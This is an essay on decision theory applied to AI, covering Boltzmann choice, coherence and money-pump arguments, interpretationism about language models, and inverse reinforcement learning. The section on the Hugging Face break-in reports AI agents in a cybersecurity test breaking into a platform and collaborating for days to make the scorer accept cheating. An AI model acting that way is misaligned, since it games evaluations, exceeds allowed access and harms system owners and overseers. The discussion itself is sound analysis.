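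This assumes less rationality than the usual theorems do, but the agent still has to behave sensibly when it faces simple bets. The Allais choices can't arise among these bets, because one of the Allais gambles has three possible prizes. Elliott also thinks that if an agent doesn't come close to treating alike the propositions it believes equivalent, it is probably too irrational for us to measure its credences. Davidson could agree with that, and the remaining disagreement is about how much rationality an agent needs and in which choices.

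### Mistakes as noise

A common alternative, called Boltzmann choice after a formula from physics, keeps the credences and utilities coherent and lets the agent choose imperfectly. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c))

where β, much like Helzner's α, sets how strongly differences in expected utility affect the choice. In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella had an expected utility of 5 and leaving it had 4. With β = 0.5, the walker takes it about 62 percent of the time. With β = 3, this rises to about 95 percent.

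Boltzmann choice gives a better account of agents that randomise. An agent that goes left 70 percent of the time at a junction fits the bare theory only if it is indifferent between left and right. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, the utility of going left is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. But for a single choice, this model also fits too easily, since some assignment of utilities will reproduce any probabilities that are all above zero.

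The formula rules out patterns of behaviour only when the same utilities have to fit several choices. If a commuter likes driving exactly as much as taking a red bus, the formula predicts that they will do each half the time. If the company adds an otherwise identical blue bus, it predicts that they will drive only a third of the time. A commuter who doesn't care about the colour of buses would presumably keep driving half the time, so that prediction would be wrong.

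The formula also predicts that mistakes are rarer when they lose more expected utility. If buying soap has an expected utility 2 higher than not buying it, and β = 3, the shopper should leave without soap only about once in 400 trips. If the shopper actually forgets it half the time, the formula can fit this only if soap is worthless to the shopper or β is zero. Neither is true of a shopper who wants soap but didn't think of it.

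We also can't read β as a measure of rationality unless we have an independent way to fix the utilities. Doubling every utility and halving β leaves the probabilities the same. A careful agent that cares only slightly about the outcomes can therefore behave like a careless one that cares a great deal. This is one of several obstacles to recovering goals from behaviour.

### Different beliefs behind the same choices

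A representation theorem may provide exactly one pair of credences and utilities, but only given a rule for combining them. In 2000, the philosopher Lyle Zynda used this point to argue against the idea that these theorems reveal what people really believe.

Suppose the walker's credences obey the laws of probability, and we replace each credence p with a belief strength of 9p + 1. Credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in dry weather become 6.4 and 4.6. These add up to 11, while certainty is 10, so they aren't probabilities on a different scale. Suppose also that the walker multiplies each outcome's utility by the matching belief strength, adds the results, and subtracts the plain sum of the utilities. Taking the umbrella scores 6.4 × 5 + 4.6 × 5 − 10 = 45. Leaving it scores 6.4 × 0 + 4.6 × 10 − 10 = 36. Each score is nine times the option's expected utility, so choosing the highest score always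 gives the same choice as maximizing expected utility. We therefore can't tell from the walker's choices which beliefs the walker has, or even whether they obey the laws of probability.

We can change the credences and still keep the usual rule. Suppose the walker thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, but outcomes matter more in the rain, so we multiply utilities by 1.2 in rain and by 0.8 in dry weather. Taking the umbrella is then worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, and leaving it is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4, as before. Savage's theorem excludes this description by assuming that an outcome is worth the same in every state.

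Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg raised a broader objection in 2011. They argued that to get from a theorem to a person's actual attitudes, we need to know that the person satisfies its axioms, that they really follow its decision rule, and that their beliefs have the form it assumes. Elliott agrees that existing theorems are far from meeting these conditions for ordinary people, and offers the theorem for irrational agents as a step towards one that meets them.

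A constructivist can reply that credences only summarise preferences, so there is no further fact about credences that the theorem leaves out. This avoids the objection, but whether the walker's credences are coherent then depends on how we choose to write down the walker's preferences, so we can't cite their coherence as evidence that the walker reasons well.

Realists can look for more evidence. If the walker has just heard a reliable forecast giving a 60 percent chance of rain, the principle of charity favours a credence of 0.6 over 0.5. Elliott likewise thinks that preferences can't determine credences by themselves, because beliefs also respond to perception and reasoning. One could also argue that expected utility gives the best explanation of the walker's choices, since Zynda's rule is more complicated and predicts nothing new. This argument seems reasonable, but it relies on a judgement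 about explanations that isn't part of the theorem.

With a machine, we can also examine the internal states that produce its behaviour. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a method that takes a candidate state inside a language model and checks whether it does what a belief, a desire or an intention normally does. Such evidence could help researchers choose between sets of credences that fit the machine's choices equally well. But they still need an account of what beliefs normally do, and that account may include the rational connections that Davidson thought essential.

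### Who has the beliefs in a conversation

Interpretationists don't require a believer to be conscious or especially intelligent. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) applies interpretationism to language models that invent names for new things. If a model merely passes on what people have written, it is hard to see how a new name could refer to anything. But if the model has beliefs, desires and intentions, it can intend the name to refer to something. Interpretationists take the fact that these attitudes would explain the model's behaviour well as evidence that it has them.

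Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), find stronger evidence for something like beliefs than for desires. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers then trained separate classifiers to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. The classifiers were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time, so the model's activity carried detailed information about the board.

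But a model can track a board without wanting to win. To judge whether a model has desires, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether its outputs are stable enough that promoting goals is the best explanation for them. They consider behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive. If the outputs are too unstable, an interpretationist should conclude that the model has no desires, rather than that it has desires and pursues them irrationally.

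It is also unclear what we should be interpreting. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman hold that each conversation with a model is a separate agent, with its own beliefs and desires. Jonathan Birch thinks that the apparent companion in a conversation is an illusion, partly because different data centres may process successive messages. Keeling and Street reply that the companion, which they call a character, arises from the interaction between the user and the model and isn't inside any one copy of the model, so it can persist even when the hardware changes. They argue that this is plausible if interpretationism is true, and leave open whether it is.

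Keeling and Street compare conversations with language models to a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Ascribing beliefs to the queen and the bard helps us predict the game efficiently, but a simpler and more robust explanation uses two minds, Roberta's and Callum's, instead of four. So efficient prediction isn't enough to justify ascribing beliefs to a character if another explanation is better. Keeling and Street argue that the best explanation of conversations with language models, unlike that of the game, does include the characters.

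Whether we judge behaviour rational can depend on whether we interpret a character or the chatbot playing it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a reckless gambler who claims to care only about money. The gambler pays £1 to swap a red lottery ticket for a blue one with the same odds and prize, then pays another £1 to swap back. This is plainly irrational if we interpret the gambler, but sensible if we interpret the chatbot as something that wants to play its part well. Dung and Thormann (2026) find that researchers use role-play terms in many different and potentially contradictory ways, so calling the gambler "just a role" doesn't settle which interpretation is right.

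Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, holds that language models have at most a limited range of mental states and perform at most one type of intentional action. If that is right, a chatbot that picks one lottery over another may only be producing a suitable reply, without preferring that lottery.

To choose its next word, a language model gives every candidate a score and turns the scores into probabilities with an exponential formula of the same form as Boltzmann choice. If we call the scores utilities, Boltzmann choice fits the model perfectly, whether or not the model wants anything. Lowering a setting called the temperature makes the highest-scoring word more likely, which has the same effect as raising β. This makes the model more predictable, but it doesn't make the model better at deciding what to do.

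### Judging a booking assistant

Suppose an AI assistant chooses between pairs of flights that differ only in price, and books the cheaper one 88 percent of the time. A utility function on price alone makes all of these bookings optimal only if it assigns every price the same utility. Some utility function on whole histories also makes them all optimal, but we can't infer from this whether the assistant is rational.

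If the user assigns a utility of 3 to the cheaper flight and 1 to the more expensive one, the Boltzmann formula gives the assistant a β of about 1. A second assistant that books the cheaper flight 98 percent of the time has a β of about 1.95, so it serves this user's goals more reliably. But if the first assistant makes mistakes only when the cheaper flight is on the second page of results, those mistakes aren't random, and fixing the search will help more than reducing the noise.

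Suppose the assistant can also buy insurance that pays £1,000 if the flight is cancelled. It values cover for strikes at £30 and cover for any cause, including strikes, at £20. If its other simple bets satisfy Elliott's axioms, and its utility is proportional to money over these amounts, it has a credence of 0.03 in a cancellation caused by a strike and only 0.02 in a cancellation of any kind. We can then say that it has incoherent beliefs, which the standard theorems wouldn't allow.

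An interpretationist can accept this verdict as long as most of what the assistant does makes sense given its beliefs and desires. But if its valuations changed with every rewording of the policy, it would have no credence for us to call irrational. We could still call the assistant unreliable, since that requires only a user with goals and a record of what the assistant booked.

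## Whether exploitation or training would force AI systems to obey the axioms

A trader could make money from the booking assistant that values cover for strikes at £30 and cover for any cause at £20. Suppose the assistant will buy or sell a policy at whatever it thinks the policy is worth. The trader sells the assistant strike cover for £30 and buys from it cover for any cause for £20, which leaves the assistant £10 down. If a strike cancels the flight, the assistant collects £1,000 on one policy, pays out £1,000 on the other and stays £10 down. If something else cancels the flight, it pays out £1,000 and collects nothing.

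A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Some writers on advanced AI have thought that the threat of such losses would push capable systems to obey the axioms, whether or not rationality requires it. If they are right, we could use expected utility theory to predict how these systems will behave without first settling whether the theory is a good norm.

### The argument and its missing theorem

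The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2007 and 2008, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. Bales states it roughly like this:

1. An agent that violates any of the axioms will accept some series of trades that leaves it with a sure loss.
2. Advanced AI systems will not accept such trades.
3. So advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms and act as if they maximised expected utility.

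The conclusion follows from the premises by the representation theorem. The second premise rests on the effort that goes into making AI systems competent. Developers work on competence directly, weaker systems lose out to stronger ones, and AI increasingly helps to improve AI. Giving money away for nothing looks like a failure of competence, so this effort should remove it.

People often cite "coherence theorems" for the first premise. The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined these theorems and found that none of them establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's aren't about losses. The Dutch book results are, but they only constrain credences. They would rule out the assistant's insurance prices, but they don't restrict what it may want. The complete class theorem comes closest. According to it, a policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities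 to the circumstances if and only if no rival policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which is part of what the argument has to show.

The remaining arguments are money pumps, which people have to construct separately for each axiom. The most thorough attempt is a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends all four axioms as requirements of rationality. His arguments are careful, but each relies on some assumption about how the agent chooses, and none is a theorem about what an agent will do.

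### An egg, an album and a dollar

Completeness is the axiom to test first, because an agent that violates it can't be represented as maximising expected utility, and because Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume that the agent satisfies completeness.

Thornley imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose an agent prefers neither. If it is indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg will make it prefer the egg. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete. The agent will still pick one when it has to, but picking arbitrarily doesn't make it indifferent.

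The agent prefers the egg with the dollar (A) to the egg alone (A-minus), and has a gap between the album (B) and each of them. It starts with A. A trader offers B for A, and the agent has no preference against the swap, so it may accept. The trader then offers A-minus for B, and again the agent may accept. If it accepts both offers, it has lost a dollar and gained nothing, even though it knew about both from the beginning.

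However, nothing in the agent's preferences makes it accept either offer. The fruit trader with cyclic preferences wants each swap and would have to act against a preference to stop, whereas the agent with the egg can stop at any point without doing so. Thornley therefore proposes that the agent never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. If it has given up A for B, it keeps B when the trader offers A-minus, so it can end up with A or B but not with A-minus, the egg and no dollar.

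Thornley also shows that the rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own responses. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces X and Y, and the rule forbids X because X is worse than A. Taking Y would go against the agent's preferences only if Y were worse than X. By transitivity, Y would then also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would have kept A.

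Gustafsson's defence of completeness relies on a principle that the rule breaks. He holds that what it is rational to choose at some point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. If the agent had found an album on its doorstep and a trader had offered an egg for it, accepting would have been fine, so on Gustafsson's principle it must also be fine after the agent has turned down A. An agent with incomplete preferences can therefore throw away a dollar without making a mistake at any step, and he concludes that the preferences are at fault.

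This may be a good argument about rationality, but it gives little support to the forecast. An engineer who wants a system to avoid sure losses can let its choices depend on what it has already turned down, and most policies that researchers consider can depend on the past anyway. The rule does require memory, and it works less well when the agent is surprised. If the album unexpectedly burns and the only options left are A-minus and something worse, the rule forbids both. Thornley would attribute any loss in such a case to the agent's ignorance, which seems fair, since agents with complete preferences also lose out when they can't foresee what will happen.

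Another worry is that the rule might slowly turn the agent into an ordinary utility maximiser, because every refusal narrows what it may do later. Sami Petersen developed a formal version of the reply, in which the agent chooses between whole plans. He argued that such an agent can avoid sure losses without acting as if its preferences were complete. In the example, the agent drops the plan that ends in A-minus because another plan ends in A. The plans that end in A and B both remain open, and they would remain open even if someone added a second dollar to A. If the agent's preferences were complete, the extra dollar would make it choose A.

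There is a better argument for completeness, I think the strongest available, that looks at average gains instead of sure losses.

John Wentworth and David Lorell made this argument in 2023. Suppose a travel assistant cares about its user's time and comfort but has no rate for trading one against the other. Tomorrow the airline will offer one of two changes to the booking, with equal probability. One saves 3 units of time but reduces comfort by 1 unit, and the other adds 3 units of comfort but takes 1 more unit of time. The assistant prefers neither change to the present booking, so it may turn down whichever it is offered. If it commits today to accepting either one, it gains an average of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit of both time and comfort compared with keeping the present booking.

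An assistant that keeps making such commitments will end up trading time for comfort at a steady rate, much as an agent with complete preferences would. Tan Zhi-Xuan replies that these internal trades are possible only under certain conditions. In this example, the assistant must know roughly how likely each offer is and be able to bind itself. If the airline offered time only at the expense of comfort, no commitment would improve both, and the gap would remain.

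### Independence and continuity

Violations of independence are harder to protect from exploitation. An agent with complete preferences might prefer a sure 1 million to a 10/11 chance of 5 million, but prefer a 10 percent chance of 5 million to an 11 percent chance of 1 million. Such an agent could face a lottery with an 89 percent chance of nothing and an 11 percent chance to choose between the sure 1 million and the 10/11 chance of 5 million.

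Before the draw, the agent plans to choose the 5 million gamble, because that gives it a 10 percent chance of 5 million overall. If it gets to choose after the draw, though, it will prefer the sure million. An agent that foresees this will pay a penny beforehand to commit itself to the gamble. It could get the same gamble for free by waiting and then choosing it, but it would have to turn down the option it prefers at the time. The agent with the egg never faced that problem, so a rule about past options is a weaker defence here.

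Bales points out that nobody has produced a sure-loss argument for continuity, and that the nearest substitute shows something weaker. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent chance of some terrible outcome, and would pay the same to avoid a 1 percent chance, a 0.01 percent chance, or any smaller chance above zero. That may be unwise, but the agent gets something it wants for its penny, so this isn't a sure loss.

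The cleaning robot illustrates how harmless such preferences might be. Suppose it always picks the policy with the lowest chance of stranding it in the hallway, and considers the number of clean rooms only to break ties. It violates continuity, since no number of clean rooms makes up for any added risk of stranding. But its ranking of policies is complete and transitive and satisfies independence, so no series of swaps, each of which it prefers, can return it to the policy it started with. A single utility number per outcome can't represent this ranking, but a pair of numbers can if the second counts only when the first are equal.

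Bales doubts that advanced systems will also avoid the weaker kind of exploitation. A system that gives infinite weight to the suffering of infinitely many people would pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it, however small. But a swindler who asks such a system for £100 and promises an infinite benefit still has to convince it that this is the best use of £100, and it probably isn't. Bales suggests that one might keep continuity as a simplifying assumption. That is reasonable for a model, but exploitation then no longer justifies the axiom.

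### Every pump needs a list of outcomes

All these pumps also depend on knowing what counts as a loss. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller is back at the starting point with less money, so the airline could claim to have pumped them. The claim would be unconvincing, because the traveller wanted to spend some time in Paris.

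The agent with the egg can give the same answer. If having the album for an afternoon is worth more than a dollar to it, then ending up with A-minus after owning the album is better than having kept A, because the dollar bought it an afternoon with the album.

A money pump argument works only if the agent ends up with what it started with, minus a dollar. If outcomes are whole histories, this never happens. In the discussion of Shah's post, a reviewer suggested starting from the assumption that an agent won't hand over unlimited money for nothing. Shah replied that this isn't a theorem either. Someone might hand over the money because they think the recipient will spend it better, or because they value the recipient's happiness.

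So the first premise holds, at best, for agents that care only about the items on some fixed list, and the argument can't supply the list.

### What immunity is worth

Even if we fix the outcomes, Bales still doubts the second premise, because being unexploitable has drawbacks and its benefits are smaller than they look.

Some organisations survive fierce competition while violating transitivity. Suppose a company board has three directors. Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, from best to worst. Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. A rival who controlled the agenda could in principle charge the board for a series of switches that returned it to its original plan. Boards vote by majority anyway, presumably because this rarely happens or because voting has other advantages.

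Being vulnerable to a money pump does a system no harm unless someone exploits it. To do that, a person has to know the system's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and be able to offer the right trades. A person in that position usually has easier methods. Fraudsters give their victims false information, and investors profit from knowing more than the people they trade with. These methods work just as well on an agent that satisfies every axiom, so an AI company might do better to teach a system to recognise fraud than to make it satisfy the axioms.

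Full compliance also takes a lot of computation, unless the system describes the world coarsely and loses detail that may matter. Bales concludes that pressure from exploitation will probably make advanced systems approximate expected utility maximisers more closely than they otherwise would, especially in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to exploit them. This conclusion leaves open how close the approximation will be, and it could be poor in unusual situations.

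### Training on results

Yudkowsky replied in a 2026 comment under Shah's post with an argument that doesn't depend on anyone exploiting the agent. He argued that almost any reinforcement learning environment that grades later outcomes will penalize strategies that run in circles. In his view, an agent could in principle have an enormous preference for histories that contain circular trades, but training would eliminate that preference.

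Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for a delivery and loses 1 for every step. The direct route takes four steps and earns 6, while a route with a pointless loop takes seven and earns 3. The robot starts out taking each route half the time, and each round of training multiplies a route's odds by exp(0.1 × reward). After 20 rounds, the odds favour the direct route by exp(6), or about 400 to 1. If the robot began with something like a preference for loops, little of it remains in its behaviour.

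The result of training depends on how the designers grade the routes. If steps carry no penalty, both routes earn 10 and training does not remove the loop. If the designers keep the penalty but add a bonus of 4 for going round the loop, that route earns 7 and training removes the direct one. Training produces an agent that cares about deliveries and not detours only because the designers did. It also has little direct effect on choices that never come up in training.

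Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, proved a result about one kind of incoherence that training does reduce. They studied models that learn to predict sequences of actions and then produce the actions they predict for a successful run. In a small game that illustrates what can go wrong, the players in the training data open with a safe move or a bold move equally often. The safe move wins 60 percent of the time. The bold move wins if the player gets the next move right, which these players do half the time.

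When asked for a winning game, the model opens boldly with probability 0.25/(0.25 + 0.30), or about 45 percent. After a bold opening it always gets the next move right, because only that move appears in winning games, so opening boldly would win every time. But the model's first move relies on a wrong forecast of its later play, and it wins only 78 percent of its games. If we retrain it on its own games, it opens boldly 58 percent of the time and wins 83 percent, and further rounds bring its win rate closer to 100 percent. Karwowski and Douglas prove that retraining models on their own actions reduces this incoherence and improves their returns. But a mismatch between a plan and its execution is not the same as a violation of the axioms, and the proof gives no reason to expect the model to satisfy completeness.

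### A pressure towards coherence

Grace defends a more modest claim than the original argument. Coherence can matter by making some behaviour more likely, even if it rules none out. An agent that notices its own conflicts has a reason to fix them, as do the people who build it, and agents without such conflicts have an advantage over agents with them.

Whether an agent is in conflict depends on its internal state. Grace imagines two parked cars, one with a couple who are happy to sit there and the other with a couple arguing over whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive off once the argument is over. Similarly, an observer can find a utility function that makes a robot's twitching count as rational, but if the robot has preferences that its twitching doesn't serve, and it can notice and correct this, its behaviour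 will change.

In another of these examples, a bot buys its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades for $2 more to get morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for a membership without the morning classes. An observer could explain these choices by supposing that the bot likes talking to salespeople. But if the bot wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these differently in each comparison, it has a reason to settle on one set of weights.

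Grace expects such repairs to leave agents much as they were, only less wasteful. A creature that trades somewhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing one exact sequence of trades. Since waste gets in the way of goals, the repaired agent should also pursue its goals more forcefully. This seems plausible for an agent that starts with ordinary goals, but Grace admits that it is a guess about how repairs go.

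Bales describes a case in which an agent would have reason to resist making preferences transitive. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and it is training a successor. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it has to drop one of these three preferences. If it drops the preference for C over A, the successor will prefer A to C and will sometimes pay to get A instead of C, which the first system regards as paying to make things worse. Grace also leaves open whether a truly incoherent creature should want to reform by its own standards.

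The pressure to obey the axioms may also be weak. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still make the Allais choices. If a system has only a tendency to behave in certain ways, and nothing like preferences, it has no internal conflict to repair. Its makers might still have reasons to change it, but those reasons would come from their own preferences.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

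In his comment, Yudkowsky cited a recent event as evidence for the answer from training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which found that agents had worked together for days to get the test's scorer to accept cheating.

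Yudkowsky held that the attack succeeded because training had produced agents that pursue results. Agents with arbitrary preferences over histories, he argued, would have been too incoherent to carry it out. One reply accepted most of this but divided the argument into the claim that outcomes are what matter to the agent and the claim that a highly competent agent of that kind will be dangerous. As Shah had argued, the second claim can't replace the first. The reply agreed that training on results is a good reason to believe the first claim, but that reason concerns how developers train AI and doesn't follow from the axioms.

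The same side of the exchange offered the analogy of a pretend stock market in a school. If the students don't care how much play money they end up with, and only want prices to hit numbers they find funny, the market will be full of easy profits that nobody takes. Another commenter objected that those students would soon run out of money, leaving the trading to people who were trying to make a profit. That is true if the market includes any such people, as real markets usually do, but the dispute is about whether AI systems will behave like them.

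Some of the disagreement was about what "coherence arguments" meant. One commenter thought the term had always included arguments about training and competition, while another used it only for the claim that an agent steering towards outcomes will do so consistently. On either usage, the break-in is evidence that these agents pursued a result persistently, at least in this test. It doesn't show whether they satisfied the axioms, because an agent with a gap between the egg and the album can be just as persistent about getting one of them.

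Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, criticises attempts to explain the attack by instrumental convergence, which is the usual explanation, and suspects that the concept is too vaguely defined to have predicted much. The answer from training is less exposed to this criticism, since it requires only that training on results produces agents that seek results.

### Incoherence as scattered error

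Anyone who expects training to make AI systems coherent would like to measure whether it does. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele and colleagues, asks whether AI systems that fail will do so by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. It runs a model on the same task many times and divides its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

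Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 10, a model that always outputs 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same squared error, but its average answer is right, so all of its error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1.

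This is different from violating the axioms. A program that always behaves like the fruit trader violates transitivity if the outcomes are just fruit and money, but its behaviour never varies, so none of its error comes from variance. An agent that is indifferent between two routes and tosses a coin to choose violates no axiom, but if the test accepts only one route, part of the agent's error will count as incoherence.

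Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of their error that came from variance (their "incoherence"). The effect of size depended on the task, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. A more incoherent model can still be more reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1, and a large one has a squared bias of 0.25 and a variance of 0.75. The large model's incoherence is 75 percent and the small one's is 20 percent, but the large model's total error is 1 rather than 5, and its answers vary less.

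## What behaviour can reveal about an AI system's goals

Hägele and colleagues could measure how far a model's answers scattered because they knew the right answer to each task. Often nobody knows an AI system's goal, so an evaluator has to infer it from the system's behaviour. This is possible if the evaluator already knows how well the system chooses actions to achieve its goal. Inferring both the goal and the quality of the choices is much harder.

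### Inferring a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to obtain reward functions for building capable machines. Engineers could instead train a machine to copy the behaviour directly, but a reward function is often a much shorter description, and it can also guide the machine in situations the demonstrator never encountered.

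Like a constant utility function, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell avoided this by looking for a reward function under which the demonstrator's policy beats every other policy by some margin. Many later methods assume that the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann formula, applied to long-run reward. A zero reward then predicts roughly random behaviour, so it no longer fits any behaviour equally well.

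Plenty of other reward functions still fit equally well. In the world with two states, A and B, suppose the agent discounts later rewards by 0.9 per step, and compare these two reward functions:

| Where the agent is and what it does | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| In A, stays | 1 | 1 |
| In A, switches | 1 | −8 |
| In B, stays | 0 | 1 |
| In B, switches | 0 | 10 |

The altered version adds 10 whenever the agent is in B and subtracts 9 whenever its action takes it to B or keeps it there. A bonus of 10 on the next step is worth 9 now, so each subtraction cancels the bonus that follows it. Whatever the agent does, its total rises by 10 if it starts in B and is unchanged otherwise. Both columns therefore rank all policies the same way, although the first describes an agent that likes being in A and the second an agent that likes moving there from B.

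Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a theorem that, when agents choose in the noisy way just described, we can't use their behaviour in one environment to tell apart rewards related by shaping, however much data we have. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions, where rewards can also differ freely in situations that the agent has no chance of reaching.

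*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows how much ambiguity different kinds of data leave about the reward, and when that ambiguity affects how people want to use it. The ambiguity is harmless in the two-state world, since both columns recommend going to A. But suppose the switch in B jams, so that pressing it leaves the agent in B. A machine trained on the original rewards would stay in A, for a total of 10. A machine trained on the altered rewards would leave A, losing 8, and then press the jammed switch forever, gaining 10 each time, for a total of −8 + 0.9 × 100 = 82.

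One remedy in the jammed-switch example is to watch the same agent in both worlds. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that if the environments differ enough, the inferred rewards will transfer to new environments, even if some ambiguity remains.

Another remedy is to assume that rewards depend only on the state. This excludes the altered column, where the reward in A depends on what the agent does there, and the remaining possibilities differ only by a constant. It works because the agent's actions affect which state it goes to. If neither button did anything, any rewards for the two states would fit its behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead narrows the possibilities by assuming that the rewards are sparse or have low rank, meaning roughly that a few independent numbers can describe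 them.

All of these results assume a rule that connects an agent's goals to its choices. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says the standard rules are well known to be wrong in most applications.

### Wanting one thing or failing at its opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer without assuming such a rule. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, which turns rewards into a policy and includes all of the person's skill, biases and forgetfulness. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if the planner, given that reward function, produces the policy we observe.

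Every possible reward function is then compatible with every policy, because the planner might ignore the rewards and produce that policy regardless.

The umbrella example shows that the problem isn't limited to such strange planners. A rational walker with utility function U takes the umbrella, which is worth 5, over leaving it, which is worth 4. Now imagine an anti-rational walker who has the utility function −U and always picks the option with the lowest expected utility. For this walker the options are worth −5 and −4, so the walker also takes the umbrella. The two will agree in every other choice as well, because

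the option with the lowest EU under −U = the option with the highest EU under U

We can't tell the walkers apart by showing them new environments, because they would choose the same way from any set of options. Random mistakes don't help either, because reversing the sign of both β and the utilities in the Boltzmann formula leaves every probability unchanged. But which description is right matters a great deal. A helpful robot would hand the walker an umbrella if it inferred U, but would hide the umbrella if it inferred −U.

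Armstrong and Mindermann measure a hypothesis's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the rational walker is about as simple as the other walker, because a program only needs to insert two minus signs to convert between them.

Simplicity also fails to exclude three accounts that they call degenerate:

- The walker wants nothing and just follows the policy.
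- The walker wants to do, at each moment, exactly what the policy prescribes, and succeeds.
- The walker wants to avoid doing what the policy prescribes, and always fails.

Suppose the shortest program for the walker's policy is 1,000 bits long. No compatible pair can be much shorter, because running the planner on the reward function gives us the policy. Each degenerate account adds only a few instructions to the policy, so it might take 1,010 bits. A sensible account, in which the walker likes being dry but forgets the umbrella when in a hurry, would have to specify which choices were mistakes, and might take 1,200 bits. If we halve a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit, a degenerate account is 2¹⁹⁰ times as probable as the sensible one.

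Even if the walker's real desires and biases give the shortest description of the walker's policy, a degenerate account can include that description as a subroutine and be nearly as short. Simplicity therefore favours the real account only slightly, at best. This part of the argument is a proof, given a programming language in which a few basic operations are short.

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that sensible accounts of behaviour are longer than the alternatives. They point out that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. In a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais choices, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A judgement about which choices are mistakes thus seems to contain information that isn't in the behaviour. The conjecture is plausible, but even if the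 accounts were equally long, we couldn't rely on simplicity to pick out the sensible one.

Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring only the reward function to be simple doesn't solve it either, because a reward function that values every outcome equally is as simple as any. This requirement could exclude an agent following a random table only if we had already assumed that the agent was rational.

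### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need what they call normative assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as choosing reasonably well. They note that people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgments often agree, so people must already share some of these assumptions.

In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues modelled planners with specific biases, such as shortsightedness, and inferred people's preferences and biases together. This method only covers the biases that researchers think to include.

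We could also study the planner when we know the goal. For example, we could tell the flight-booking assistant to find the cheapest flight and learn that it misses flights on the second page of results. Then, when we don't know its goal, we would treat a missed flight on the second page as an oversight rather than a preference. This assumes that the assistant plans the same way whatever its goal is, which may not be true.

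A third source of evidence about a system's goals is its internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand against Bob and calls rather than folds. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and judge from his confident manner that he will. If Alice were a computer program, we could read it and see whether it calls when the estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it. But we would have to trust that the variable named "chance of winning" really represents that, and a neural network doesn't have such labels.

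### Agents and devices

Some researchers try only to measure how much it helps to describe a system as having a goal. If they allowed every possible goal, the result would be the same for every system, so they restrict the goals that each measure covers.

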